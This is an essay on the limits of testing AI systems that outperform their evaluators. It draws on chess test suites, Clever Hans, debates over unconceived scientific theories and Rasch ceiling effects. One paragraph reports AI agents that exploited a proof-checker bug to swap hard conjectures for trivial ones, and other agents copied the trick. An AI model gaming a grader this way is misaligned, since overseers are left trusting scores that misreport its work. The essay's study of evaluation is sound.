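# Evaluating systems whose capabilities lie beyond what evaluators can conceive

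## What a test requires its makers to know

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks, grading what it does, and inferring from the grades what it can do. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to release, and businesses use them to judge which jobs it could take over. These methods were developed for systems less capable than the people testing them. It is much less clear whether they still work when the system is more capable than the evaluator (whoever designs, runs or grades the test), especially if it has abilities the evaluator has never imagined.

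Chess shows the difficulty most clearly. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the AI policy researcher David Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to measure the progress of chess programs. The program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster, so grandmasters could judge whether it had found the best move or at least avoided a blunder. That method would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s, though, the moves grandmasters chose were not always the ones that won games. Ten years later, engines were stronger than any human, and a grandmaster's grades would have meant nothing. Chess programs can still be ranked by their wins and losses against one another, whether or not any human understands the moves. Most abilities can't be measured through direct competition, and those are the ones that worry Manheim.

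The thought experiment has a real counterpart in the 24 positions that Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec put together in 1982 to test humans and machines. According to Kopec Chess Services, all but two had a single move deemed best. About a decade later, in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec gave the positions to six chess engines, which scored between 11 and 15. Four of the engines also had ratings on a Swedish list based on hundreds of games per program, and the test ranked those four in the same order as the list. So an expert's answer key tracked playing strength, at least among programs weaker than the expert. But the table that converted scores into ratings put all scores from 17 to 24 in one band, "2400+", so a strong master and a world champion could have received the same rating. ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* notes that the test has since lost its significance.

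### The parts of a test

A capability is something a system can do under some conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. An item is one question or task, and a benchmark is a collection of items with a rule for scoring them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* calls the typical benchmark a grab-bag. Ground truth is the answer or outcome a grader uses to mark a response right or wrong, such as the known best move in the Bratko-Kopec test.

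Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean far better at a task than the best humans. One well-known scale of AI levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, requires only that a system outperform every human, by any margin. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher standard for general superintelligence, requiring the system to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Manheim's "far" matters for testing because it is much easier to find out that a system has passed the best human than to find out by how much.

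The phrase "whether or not anyone has seen it do so" also matters. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour whose average score, over many questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings. This definition is sensible for an engineer, but it has no obvious place for an ability that nobody has thought to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a broader definition, in which evaluations cover unplanned and emerging capabilities as well as planned ones. A regulator would understandably want that coverage, but it is less clear how anyone would provide it.

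Any test, from a driving exam to an AI benchmark, needs five things: an idea of what to test, items of suitable difficulty, a way to grade responses, a scale for the results, and a way to infer ability from scores. Each depends in a different way on what the maker can conceive.

A test's makers need an idea of what to test. Measurement specialists call this target a construct, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains as a general attribute that nobody can observe directly and that testers measure through items that depend on it. The items may cover too little of the construct, as when a benchmark labelled "reasoning" contains only arithmetic word problems. Experts usually check for this by comparing the items with the definition, but they catch only the omissions they can name. How much the makers have to conceive of depends heavily on how they describe the target. To test whether a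 system "wins at chess", they need to know only the rules. But half of the positions in the Bratko-Kopec chess test probed a strategic theme, the pawn lever, and it took strong players to think of testing that. Some targets look like one ability but are several. *Superhuman isn't well specified* imagines a persuader that is superhuman at getting people to donate five dollars but worse than a human at getting them to join a monastery.

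A test item is suitably difficult when some of the systems under test pass it and others fail. The makers of a test need not be able to solve its hardest items themselves, because they can borrow knowledge from others. Lang and Smith, who describe themselves as poor chess players, assembled about 5,500 positions for *A Test Suite for Chess Programs* (1993) by running chess books through an optical scanner. The knowledge in their test came from those books. A test therefore depends on what all its contributors, human or not, can supply together. Even with the books, Lang and Smith thought it too difficult to produce a set that was free of errors, hard enough for the world's best players and broad enough to cover the game.

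A test maker's limits show most plainly in grading. Several researchers had taken chess positions from grandmaster games and counted the grandmaster's move as the correct answer. Lang and Smith objected that such a test presumably cannot measure a player stronger than those grandmasters. An answer key can improve with use, however. After many computers had taken one popular set of 300 positions, testers knew of 24 alternative solutions and one plainly wrong answer. Such corrections are possible only while someone is willing to investigate when a machine disagrees with the key and able to see when the machine is right.

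The maker of a test has to be able to explain what a difference in scores means, which is hard for someone who has seen only a narrow range of ability. A chess test by J. B. Nielsen awarded points whose total was meant to approximate a player's Swedish rating. Across 46 computers, the predictions had a standard deviation of about 80 points. The prediction for Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, was 379 points too low, and Lang and Smith suspected that the point system worked only for players within a narrow band of strength. Benchmark percentages have a similar weakness. According to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, they can put models in a rough order but give little support to a claim such as "more than halfway to superhuman coding".

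The remaining step is to infer ability from the score. Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, and someone concludes that it reasons well. To trust that conclusion, the evaluator has to think of other ways the model could have got the same score. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to sums. An official study in 1904 concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight, because he was reading faces. The examiners knew enough arithmetic, but they had not thought of this other ability.

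Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the agents had proved the original conjectures. Genewein and colleagues say that automated graders mostly look for behaviour that their builders anticipated.

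Evaluators may fail to meet some of these demands while still meeting others. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways in which benchmarking breaks down as models improve: people can no longer write frontier questions reliably, verify the reference answers, assess whole solutions, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. The list covers test items and grading thoroughly but leaves out abilities that nobody thought to test, perhaps because the paper tries out its method in mathematics, where the target is already chosen.

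### Four ways to fall short of a system

"Beyond what the evaluator can conceive" can describe at least four different situations, and arguments about superhuman AI slide between them easily.

In the mildest case, the evaluator cannot solve the task but can recognize a solution. Someone who has never solved a Rubik's cube can see at a glance that one is finished. Manheim correctly expected this to be true of mathematics, since people can check proofs they could not have found. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and another of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, which was formalized for a computer proof checker.

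The problem is worse when the evaluator cannot grade the answer. Manheim supposes an AI system that detects cancer on a scan where no human can see any. An evaluator who grades the system against radiologists' labels would mark its correct answer wrong. The patient's diagnosis a year later could reveal the mistake, if someone checks it against the earlier result. Mistakes in grading treatment recommendations are harder to discover. Suppose the system recommends a drug that would work better but that the guidelines advise against. If the doctors overrule it, the patient never takes the drug, so there is no outcome to show that the system was right.

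Then there are abilities the evaluator has not thought of. This was the trouble with Clever Hans, and it is separate from the other two, since the examiners could do every sum and mark every answer. Such an ability is unconceived: nobody in the relevant community has thought of it, although they could. (The philosopher Kyle Stanford's New Induction, an argument that scientists probably still overlook well-supported rivals to their theories because they repeatedly did so before, is about the unconceived in this sense.)

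The last category is abilities that the evaluator could never understand, even with patient teaching. A dog cannot learn what a prime number is. An ability as far beyond humans as prime numbers are beyond dogs would be inconceivable, so nobody can give an example and explain it.

People cannot tell from the inside whether a concept they lack is one they have not yet conceived or one they cannot conceive. The difference shows when somebody tries to teach it to them. The best evidence again comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that its play contains features absent from human games. The researchers extracted some of its concepts and had four of the world's top grandmasters study example positions. All four improved on their baseline performance, so those concepts were unconceived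 but learnable. This evidence is limited because there were only four players, and because the researchers had first checked that each concept could be taught to another AI system, which might have screened out the stranger ones.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general version of the same check, in which a person is taught the machine's concept and then tested on how accurately they predict where it applies in new cases. A person who passes shows that the concept can be learned, but one who fails might have passed with a better teacher or another month.

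### More of an ability, or a new one

A system may have more of a familiar ability, by being faster, more accurate or able to keep going for longer, or it may do something of a new kind. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) repeats a similar distinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: speed superintelligence resembles a faster human, collective superintelligence resembles a group of humans, and quality superintelligence does what humans cannot.

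Evaluators can fail to notice even a higher level of a familiar ability. Manheim's example is the self-driving car, which by his account already has fewer accidents than human drivers. Because it has to obey the speed limit, nobody finds out whether it would stay safer than a human at much higher speeds. But it is easy to describe a test that would show this, using a faster car on a closed track. Similarly, when every strong candidate gets full marks on an exam (a ceiling effect), its maker at least knows that the next exam should be harder. For a new kind of ability, there may be no existing test to extend.

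Nobody knows whether today's progress consists mostly of more of the same or of new kinds of thinking. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing recombine human concepts and owe their superhuman results to speed and memory. They call this the abstraction barrier. As an example, they imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, all of it from before Newton, and find it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. This argument rests mostly on intuition, because nobody has run the experiment at that scale, and they present the barrier as an open question. If they are right to take it seriously, rising scores so far could reflect greater mastery of concepts that humans already had. The two kinds of progress can also be hard to tell apart in practice. A proof that would take a human ten thousand years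 of routine search is more of the same in principle, but it may look like a new kind of thinking to the person reading it.

In an online discussion, Manheim questioned whether the far end of this spectrum, achievements wholly inaccessible to human minds, is a coherent idea. Superhuman chess is still chess, and people can follow AlphaZero's games even where the style is alien. A superintelligent composer might write music that every human hears as static, but Manheim was not sure that such genius exists.

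The writer Gwern Branwen answered with chess endgame databases, which list provably best play for positions with few pieces. Some of their wins take fifty moves and follow no principle a player could learn; the moves are known to be best because every continuation has been checked. Manheim replied that exhaustive search does not show that a greater intelligence would have an insight humans lack. Another participant thought Manheim had the burden of proof backwards, since there is no particular reason why human minds should be able to understand everything. The philosopher Colin McGinn goes further and argues that humans may be unable to solve some problems, including how the mind relates to the body, because of how human minds work.

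Manheim's reply seems right as far as it goes. The databases prove that correct play can go beyond what humans can explain, but they don't show whether any mind would have a better explanation. McGinn's examples are problems that nobody has solved, so they cannot show what a solution beyond human grasp would look like. The idea has not been refuted, but it still lacks a clear example. Branwen also made a point more relevant to testing, that if other algorithms can predict or compress the composer's apparent static, then it has structure, and people can establish this without hearing any music in it.

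Detecting an ability is therefore different from understanding it. It is still an open question whether people can build tests that distinguish levels of ability they cannot imagine and, if not, which of a test's five parts would stop them.

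## The record of scientists failing to conceive the next theory

The examiners of Clever Hans overlooked an explanation for the horse's success that a psychologist later found. Scientific experts have often overlooked explanations, sometimes for centuries, and several philosophers have argued from that history that today's scientists are doing the same. Whether they are right matters for testing, because science has the longest record of how well people anticipate things they have not yet thought of.

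John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that a hypothesis is not probably true just because it accounts for all the known facts, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both do. He thought there were probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" because we have experienced nothing similar. The passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, leaves unclear whether more experience would let us conceive of these hypotheses, which would make them unconceived rather than inconceivable. Later authors have mostly written about the unconceived, since their examples are theories that somebody eventually produced.

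Nineteenth-century physicists disagreed about whether light was a stream of particles or a wave in some medium. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is faster in air. The French physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that this refuted the particle theory, and he argued that even if it did, it could not prove the wave theory. Disproving one of two contradictory theorems in geometry proves the other, but physicists don't know that the two hypotheses they are discussing are the only ones possible. Duhem asked why light could not be something else altogether. Physicists later described light using quantum theory, which neither side had considered.

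Duhem criticized what philosophers call eliminative inference, which means listing the possible explanations, refuting all but one, and accepting the one that remains. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, illustrates it with a murder in a secluded manor. If one of five people must have done it and the evidence clears four, the fifth is guilty. This works because nobody else was in the house. If a stranger could have climbed in through a window, the fifth may be innocent even if the evidence clearing the other four is flawless.

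It is hard to show that a list of theories is incomplete without naming one that is missing, so some philosophers tried to construct the missing theories. For any theory, they proposed a rival in which the world obeys that theory only while someone is looking. They also proposed adding to Newton's physics the claim that the whole universe is drifting at a constant speed, which Newton's own laws make undetectable. Kyle Stanford found neither kind of rival convincing. He argued that the first repeats Descartes' deceiving demon and would count equally against believing in rocks and trees, and that the second just attaches an untestable claim to a theory that doesn't need it.

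Stanford preferred Lawrence Sklar's idea of "transient" underdetermination, in which two theories make different predictions but the evidence so far supports them about equally, so that later evidence could decide between them. A single case would matter little, but *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (Stanford 2001) argues that whenever scientists decide whether to believe a theory, there is probably a rival they have not thought of that fits their evidence equally well. Sklar had taken it for granted that vast numbers of respectable hypotheses had not yet been thought of. Stanford thought this needed evidence, and he looked for it in the history of science.

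### The New Induction

Stanford developed the argument at length in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Magnus lays it out in three steps:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to their favourite theories, which were successful at the time.
2. So present scientists are failing to conceive of alternatives to their own favourite theories.
3. So we should not believe our best present theories insofar as they result from eliminative inference.

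The first step is a historical claim that depends on what counts as an alternative. Stanford's paper *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* sets two conditions. The evidence available at the time must have supported the alternative well, and the alternative must have been serious enough that scientists later adopted it. The second condition excludes skeptical hypotheses such as Descartes's evil demon.

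The next step, the induction that gives the argument its name, assumes that people today are no better than their predecessors at thinking of all the possibilities. People today have far better instruments and far more data, but Stanford is concerned with the ability to come up with alternatives, and he suspects that its limits are those of human thinking in general.

Stanford accepts the detective's reasoning in the manor, and he agrees that today's theories have much better support than any rival anyone has actually produced. His conclusion applies only to theories about remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter, the distant past of the Earth and the far reaches of the universe, where he thinks scientists often reason by elimination and cannot be confident that their lists of candidates are complete. He recommends using these theories to predict and intervene without believing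 their descriptions of the world, a position called instrumentalism. His opponents are scientific realists, who think our best theories are at least approximately true.

The pessimistic induction, an older argument from history, holds that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past turned out to be. Stanford's evidence is instead that past scientists failed to conceive of the theories that would replace their own. Much of the later debate is about whether this difference matters.

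### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Most of Stanford's evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. According to *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011), Stanford chose biology because he expected the pattern to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also wanted scientists recent enough to share modern biologists' basic assumptions.

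Charles Darwin published pangenesis, his theory of heredity, in 1868. According to Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not*, the theory held that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing and gather in the reproductive cells. The offspring receives dormant gemmules, which direct its growth when they become active. A child would have its mother's nose because it had received gemmules from her nose. The theory also explained how a change acquired during life could be inherited, since an altered organ would shed altered gemmules. Amputated limbs could grow back because gemmules were attracted to the wound, and an ancestor's features could reappear because some gemmules stayed dormant for generations.

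Darwin publicly called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis" but was much more confident in private. He told the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was now stillborn, it would one day reappear, "begotten by some other father". He also admitted to Hooker that it was "abominably wildly, horridly speculative", but the Darwin Correspondence Project reports that he never completely gave it up.

In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, the parent's body causes the child's body through gemmules. Another possibility is that both bodies are effects of the same hereditary material, which passes down the generations and shapes a new body each time. The mother's nose then has no influence on the child's nose, and the two are alike because they have a common cause. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind. Sample (2015), in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, quotes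 Stanford's finding that Darwin showed no sign of having considered and rejected a common cause, although it promised to explain the main facts of inheritance just as well.

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed such a theory in 1875, after failing to find gemmules by transfusing blood between rabbits. In his theory, a hereditary material that he called the stirp passes from parent to child without spreading through the rest of the body. According to Stanford, the theory perplexed Darwin and other scientists so much that it gained no credibility. Their perplexity is Stanford's best evidence that they had not simply considered the idea and rejected it. People who have rejected an idea after considering it can usually say what is wrong with it, but Darwin had trouble even understanding what Galton was proposing.

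Some evidence weakens this example. A younger colleague who spent more than five years on unsuccessful experiments connected with pangenesis later wrote that Darwin had seen continuous hereditary material as a logical possibility and had wanted to rule it out by experiment. The colleague wrote this after the idea had become famous, so hindsight may have influenced his memory. Darwin also had a reason to prefer his own theory. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard had induced epileptic convulsions in guinea pigs by surgery and claimed that their young inherited the tendency. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, these experiments convinced Darwin. Inherited injuries are easy to explain by pangenesis but not by a theory in which hereditary material takes nothing from the body. The evidence as Darwin understood it therefore slightly favored pangenesis, so the rival was not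 equally supported, though this does not show that Darwin had clearly conceived of the rival before Galton published it.

Galton assumed that each hereditary unit takes effect automatically and did not consider that its effect might depend on the units around it. He also assumed that the hereditary material itself grows into the organs of the body. Classical genetics later rejected both assumptions.

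The German biologist August Weismann called the hereditary substance in the reproductive cells the germ-plasm. His main book on it dates to 1892 (Zou, *The Germ-Plasm*). He wanted to explain how the descendants of one fertilized egg become muscle in one place and skin in another. He concluded that the hereditary material is divided up as the embryo grows, so that each kind of cell ends up with only its own part. It did not occur to him that every cell might keep a complete copy and use only some of it. Weismann is the clearest of Stanford's three examples because he argued explicitly that the material must be divided. Someone who argues that something must be so has usually considered every option he can think of, and Weismann did not think of the right one.

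### Mechanics from Aristotle to Einstein

Stanford thinks the same thing happened across most of science. His best-known example outside biology is the sequence of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern physics. He claims that at each stage, the evidence for the accepted theory also strongly supported the theories that would replace it, which nobody had yet conceived.

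Astronomers' attempts to explain Mercury's orbit show how a list of possible explanations can leave out the right one. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 their calculations led them to Neptune. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, so they proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and astronomers had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein developed his general theory of relativity.

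But mechanics is weaker evidence for Stanford than heredity is. Magnus asks what a physicist in 1785 should have made of Einstein's special theory of relativity, had someone proposed it. Everything physicists had observed moved too slowly for them to tell relativity's predictions from those of the older theory. The data therefore fitted both theories, but did not necessarily support them equally. By the standards of 1785, effects that appear only near the speed of light would have looked like pure fantasy. Sample also doubts that the evidence of earlier periods gave the later theories compelling support.

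It is unclear what makes an alternative theory a serious one. Stanford judges this in hindsight, counting an alternative as serious if scientists eventually accepted it. Magnus answers with a science-fiction story in which people wake up and discover that they have been living in a computer simulation. They would then be right to believe it, but that gives no one a reason to take the idea seriously now. If it did, we would have to take every sceptical fantasy seriously. So whether a theory is a serious possibility depends on what people know at the time.

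Sample reports two replies from Stanford. The first is that the heredity cases fall within a short period in which scientists shared the same background, so the standards had no time to change. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to the much longer history of mechanics. The second is that even if something about an era explains why its scientists missed a theory, our own era presumably has limitations too. That is plausible but vague. Stanford deliberately avoids saying why Darwin missed the common cause, and if the reason was a personal quirk, we can infer little about anyone else from his case.

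### The catch-all

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, thinks the argument is stronger without the induction. His version uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a theory *h* and some evidence *e*, it says:

P(h given e) = P(h) × P(e given h) ÷ [P(h) × P(e given h) + P(not-h) × P(e given not-h)]

P(h) is how probable the theory was beforehand, and P(e given h) is how strongly the theory led us to expect the evidence. Scientists can at least argue sensibly about these. The difficult term is P(e given not-h), the probability of the evidence if the theory is false, because "not-h" covers every alternative theory, including those nobody has thought of. Philosophers call the unlisted alternatives the catch-all. Wesley Salmon called the question of how likely the catch-all makes the evidence "utterly intractable",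 because answering it would mean predicting the future of science.

Suppose two known theories, A and B, each have a 40% probability before an experiment, which leaves 20% for theories nobody has listed. The experiment then gives a result that had a 90% probability under A and 5% under B.

| How likely the unlisted theories made the result | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 95% |
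| 10% | 90% |
| 90% (as likely as A made it) | 64% |

The experiment is the same in every row, and B does equally badly in all of them. The experimenters cannot tell from their measurements which row describes their situation.

The catch-all's starting share also matters. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that if there is probably an unconceived theory as plausible as our best one, the catch-all deserves at least as large a share as our best theory. In that case the best theory can never get much above one half, however many known rivals fail. In the example, if A, B and the catch-all start with a third each and the catch-all predicts the result as well as A does, A ends up at 49%. Experiments can't easily shrink the catch-all's share, since a theory that nobody has stated makes no predictions to test. Discovering one of the missing theories may not shrink it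 either. The new theory could take its probability from the catch-all, but its discovery also suggests that other theories might still be missing.

Salmon's way out was to compare only the theories we have. In the example, the result favours A over B by 18 to 1, and no catch-all is needed to work that out. Rowbottom objects that beating B does not make A likely to be true. He adds that even the comparison can mislead, because people may not know what their own theories predict. For at least a hundred years after Newton, it was unclear how much his mechanics could explain, since nobody had yet worked out many of the models needed to apply it. (Rowbottom makes a similar argument about experiments that nobody has conceived.)

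This version does not project the past into the future, so it matters little that Stanford studied so few cases. But the formula applies equally to the murder in the manor, where the detective cannot put a number on the stranger at the window either. If a missing number were enough to forbid belief, we would have to give up most of what we think we know. Rowbottom's challenge is pressing only where there is positive reason to expect unlisted rivals, and the reason he gives is Stanford's history, which he takes as given. His challenge therefore still depends on how good that history is.

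### What realists say in reply

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, thinks it would be foolish to deny that scientists typically fail to conceive of later theories, but he calls the argument "something of a novel red herring". Realists had already answered the older pessimistic induction by believing only the parts of a theory that are likely to survive. If they can identify those parts, it does not matter that no one has conceived of the next theory. Thomson, Millikan, Rutherford and Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge, and physicists could manipulate things that had it.

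Stanford objects that realists can identify the surviving parts of a theory only in hindsight. Nineteenth-century physicists kept much of the mathematics of Fresnel's wave theory of light, and later physicists dropped the ether he thought the waves travelled through. We can now easily say which part deserved belief. Chakravartty accepts that realists need a test they can apply in advance, and proposes that they believe in a property when they know its causal behaviour well enough to manipulate it systematically. This test is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal because it leaves out whatever scientists infer but cannot manipulate.

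Magnus disagrees that the argument is a red herring. A realist can answer the pessimistic induction by saying that today's theories are better than the old ones. To answer Stanford in the same way, the realist would have to say that today's theorists are better at thinking of every serious alternative, which is much harder to support. The philosopher Peter Lipton compared the progress of science to natural selection, in which we should expect past theories to have failed if the good ones survive. Magnus replies that selection can only act on theories that someone has imagined. He also thinks scientists do not imagine them all because they make progress by working within a shared framework, and would get nowhere if they waited until they had surveyed every possibility. Magnus's argument is more convincing, since Chakravartty's reply protects parts of theories but does not explain why scientists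 fail to imagine the alternatives.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber raise a more damaging objection, which Ruhmkorff takes up. Stanford's evidence is mostly about three individuals over 25 years, when few people were working on heredity. Other scientists supplied what the three had missed, and did so fairly soon by historical standards. A larger community with more time might find all the serious alternatives even if each of its members is bad at finding them.

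Stanford answers that the space of serious possibilities seems to have no definite edges, so no finite search gives much confidence that it is complete. Ruhmkorff thinks Stanford has no evidence for this. The history shows that people often miss alternatives that exist, but not that there is always another one, just as a poor record of spotting tigers does not show that there is always a tiger nearby. Ruhmkorff also thinks the sample is biased, because Stanford's three scientists proposed successive theories of the same phenomena. At most one theory in such a series can be right by today's standards, so the earlier theorists were bound to appear to have missed something.

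If each field had only a handful of plausible theories, its history would still look exactly like the one Stanford describes, but each theory that scientists had missed and later found would leave fewer to find. The record is therefore consistent with there being many theories still to conceive or almost none. This is the most serious problem for the New Induction. Even so, Ruhmkorff thinks that anyone who fully believes a theory because its rivals failed needs some reason to think there are no other rivals, and he says realists have yet to provide one.

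Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, suggests that a failed search for rival theories can be a reason to think there are none, provided that scientists would probably have found a rival if one existed. That probability depends on the field, how open its scientists are to new ideas, how large and skilled their community is, and how long they have had the theory.

Critics also complain that three scientists are too few to support a conclusion about all of science. Stanford can reply that he looked where he expected the pattern to be hardest to find, and that he lists other episodes more briefly. More cases of the same sort would enlarge the sample, but they would not remove the bias Ruhmkorff describes or answer the complaint that pangenesis was never a well-tested theory.

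### How other biologists treated pangenesis

Novick and Scholl develop that complaint. They agree that Darwin failed to conceive of a common cause and trusted his theory of pangenesis too much, but they argue that other biologists did not make his mistake. George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis brought many facts together better than any earlier attempt, but he objected that every element of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino complained that it rested on one unknown after another, starting with the existence of the gemmules.

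Both critics were applying an old standard called *vera causa*, Latin for "true cause". It requires independent evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce effects of the relevant kind, no matter how much the cause would explain. Nobody in the nineteenth century could meet this standard for heredity, and Novick and Scholl trace how biologists gradually met it in the twentieth.

When a white-eyed female fruit fly mated with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally had red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters had white eyes and a few sons had red. Calvin Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes failed to separate, so that an egg received both or neither. Under the microscope, he found that the exceptional daughters had an extra chromosome. Because the exceptional eggs had the same parentage as the ordinary ones and differed only in their X chromosomes,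 Bridges could attribute the difference in eye colour to the chromosome without first listing and refuting every other theory of heredity.

The work on DNA went similarly. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA extracted from a dangerous strain of bacteria could turn a harmless strain into the dangerous form, and that the change was heritable. Sceptics suspected that some protein in the extract was responsible. Researchers eventually reduced the protein content to at most 0.02%, and the extract still transformed the bacteria. At a meeting in 1954 a scientist named Cooper suggested that the DNA might only be protecting a protein that caused the change. So alternatives remained, and some may have gone unconceived. But any alternative now had to involve something that stayed close to the DNA and worked in tiny amounts, which experimenters knew how to look for.

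This answer works well for some claims and poorly for others, as Novick and Scholl acknowledge. They think it very unlikely that anyone will overturn the finding that DNA can transmit traits. But biologists also presumed for some time that DNA was the only basis of heredity, and recent work attributes some inheritance to epigenetic marks, chemical changes that affect how genes are used. Claims that nothing else is involved are as vulnerable to unconceived alternatives as ever. Novick and Scholl also say that one case study cannot show how widely the standard applies, even within biology. Their history partly supports Stanford, since Lewes used pangenesis to organize facts without believing it, which is roughly what Stanford recommends.

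### Which fields the argument reaches

Stanford is inconsistent about the scope of his argument. When he is careful, as Magnus shows, he limits it to eliminative inferences from lists of alternatives that scientists have no good reason to think complete. Elsewhere he extends it to the claims that rocks are made of atoms, that humans and spiders share an ancestor, and that gravity bends the light of distant stars. He defended a broad reading again in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis* (2009).

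Magnus prefers to examine such claims one at a time. Observations during eclipses show that the sun's gravity bends light, and the sun is a typical star, so extending the result to other stars does not require eliminating rival theories. He thinks the claim that humans and spiders share an ancestor may not depend on elimination either. To assess the claims for gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) and dark energy, someone would have to look at how physicists argue for them, but he suggests that even committed realists should be cautious about both.

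Sorting fields in this way is hard because people who are bad at judging whether a list is complete will also be bad at judging which fields have complete lists. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives an example from the study of human origins. Researchers argued bitterly over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and then spread, or evolved in several regions and interbred with different archaic populations. A list that covers every case is easy to write: in Africa only, elsewhere only, both, or neither. As genetic data came in, the debate came to be among many theories with different amounts of interbreeding between different populations. The complete list did not help because its entries were too general to test against one another.

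The historical record is strong evidence that individual scientists, including very good ones, often fail to think of the theory that will replace their own and do not notice the gap. Most of the critics accept this. The record is weaker evidence about large communities that have searched for a long time, and it gives little reason to think that any particular theory accepted today has an equally good rival. Doubt about a current theory is most reasonable where scientists accept it mainly because the known alternatives failed and where they cannot isolate or manipulate the thing it describes, as with parts of cosmology and the remote past. It is least reasonable where they can change one thing, hold the rest fixed and watch what happens. Most claims fall in between, and a scientist's sense of having thought of everything, which Weismann had when he was wrong, is little help in placing them.

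## When a test can no longer tell strong systems apart

Testers can see a ceiling effect in their results, whereas August Weismann had no warning that his list of possibilities was incomplete. Specialists in educational testing can calculate how much information a test loses when scores bunch together at the top, and the calculation is the same for schoolchildren and language models.

### How precision runs out

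They often start from the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It places test-takers and items on a single scale. Each test-taker has an ability, each item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. The scale's zero point is arbitrary.

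An answer is most informative when the tester could not have predicted it. A tester learns almost nothing by asking a mathematician to add two and two. In the Rasch model, the information from one item is P(1 − P), where P is the test-taker's chance of success. This is highest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain. The standard error is roughly how far off the estimate of ability is likely to be, and it equals 1 ÷ √(total information from all items). Wright (1977) points out in *Misunderstanding the Rasch Model* that precision depends mainly on the number of items as long as the chance of success on each is between about one-eighth and seven-eighths. Outside that range, how well the items' difficulty matches the test-taker's ability matters much more.

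Suppose a test has 100 items, all of difficulty 0.

| Ability | Expected score | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | practically none |
| 2 | 88 | 0.31 | 3 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3 | 1.2 | 51% |
| 7 | 99.9 | 3.3 | 91% |

On an item of difficulty 6, the test-taker at 5 would succeed 27% of the time and the one at 7 would succeed 73% of the time. But if both take this test, they will both get 100 nearly half the time.

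Adding more items of the same kind barely helps. To measure the person at 7 as precisely as these 100 items measure the person at 2, a tester would need about 11,500 of them. With 100 items of difficulty 6 instead, the standard error for both strong test-takers would be about 0.23, small enough to tell them apart easily. But somebody has to be able to supply those items and know their difficulty.

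Statisticians normally estimate ability by finding the value that makes the observed answers most likely. For a score of 99 on this test, that value is 4.6. A score of 100 has no such value, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score a little more likely. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, calls such results "indefinitely located" and lists ways to give them a number anyway. One common convention treats a score of 100 as 99.5. On this test, it would assign everyone with full marks an ability of 5.3, whether their true ability was 5, 7 or 20.

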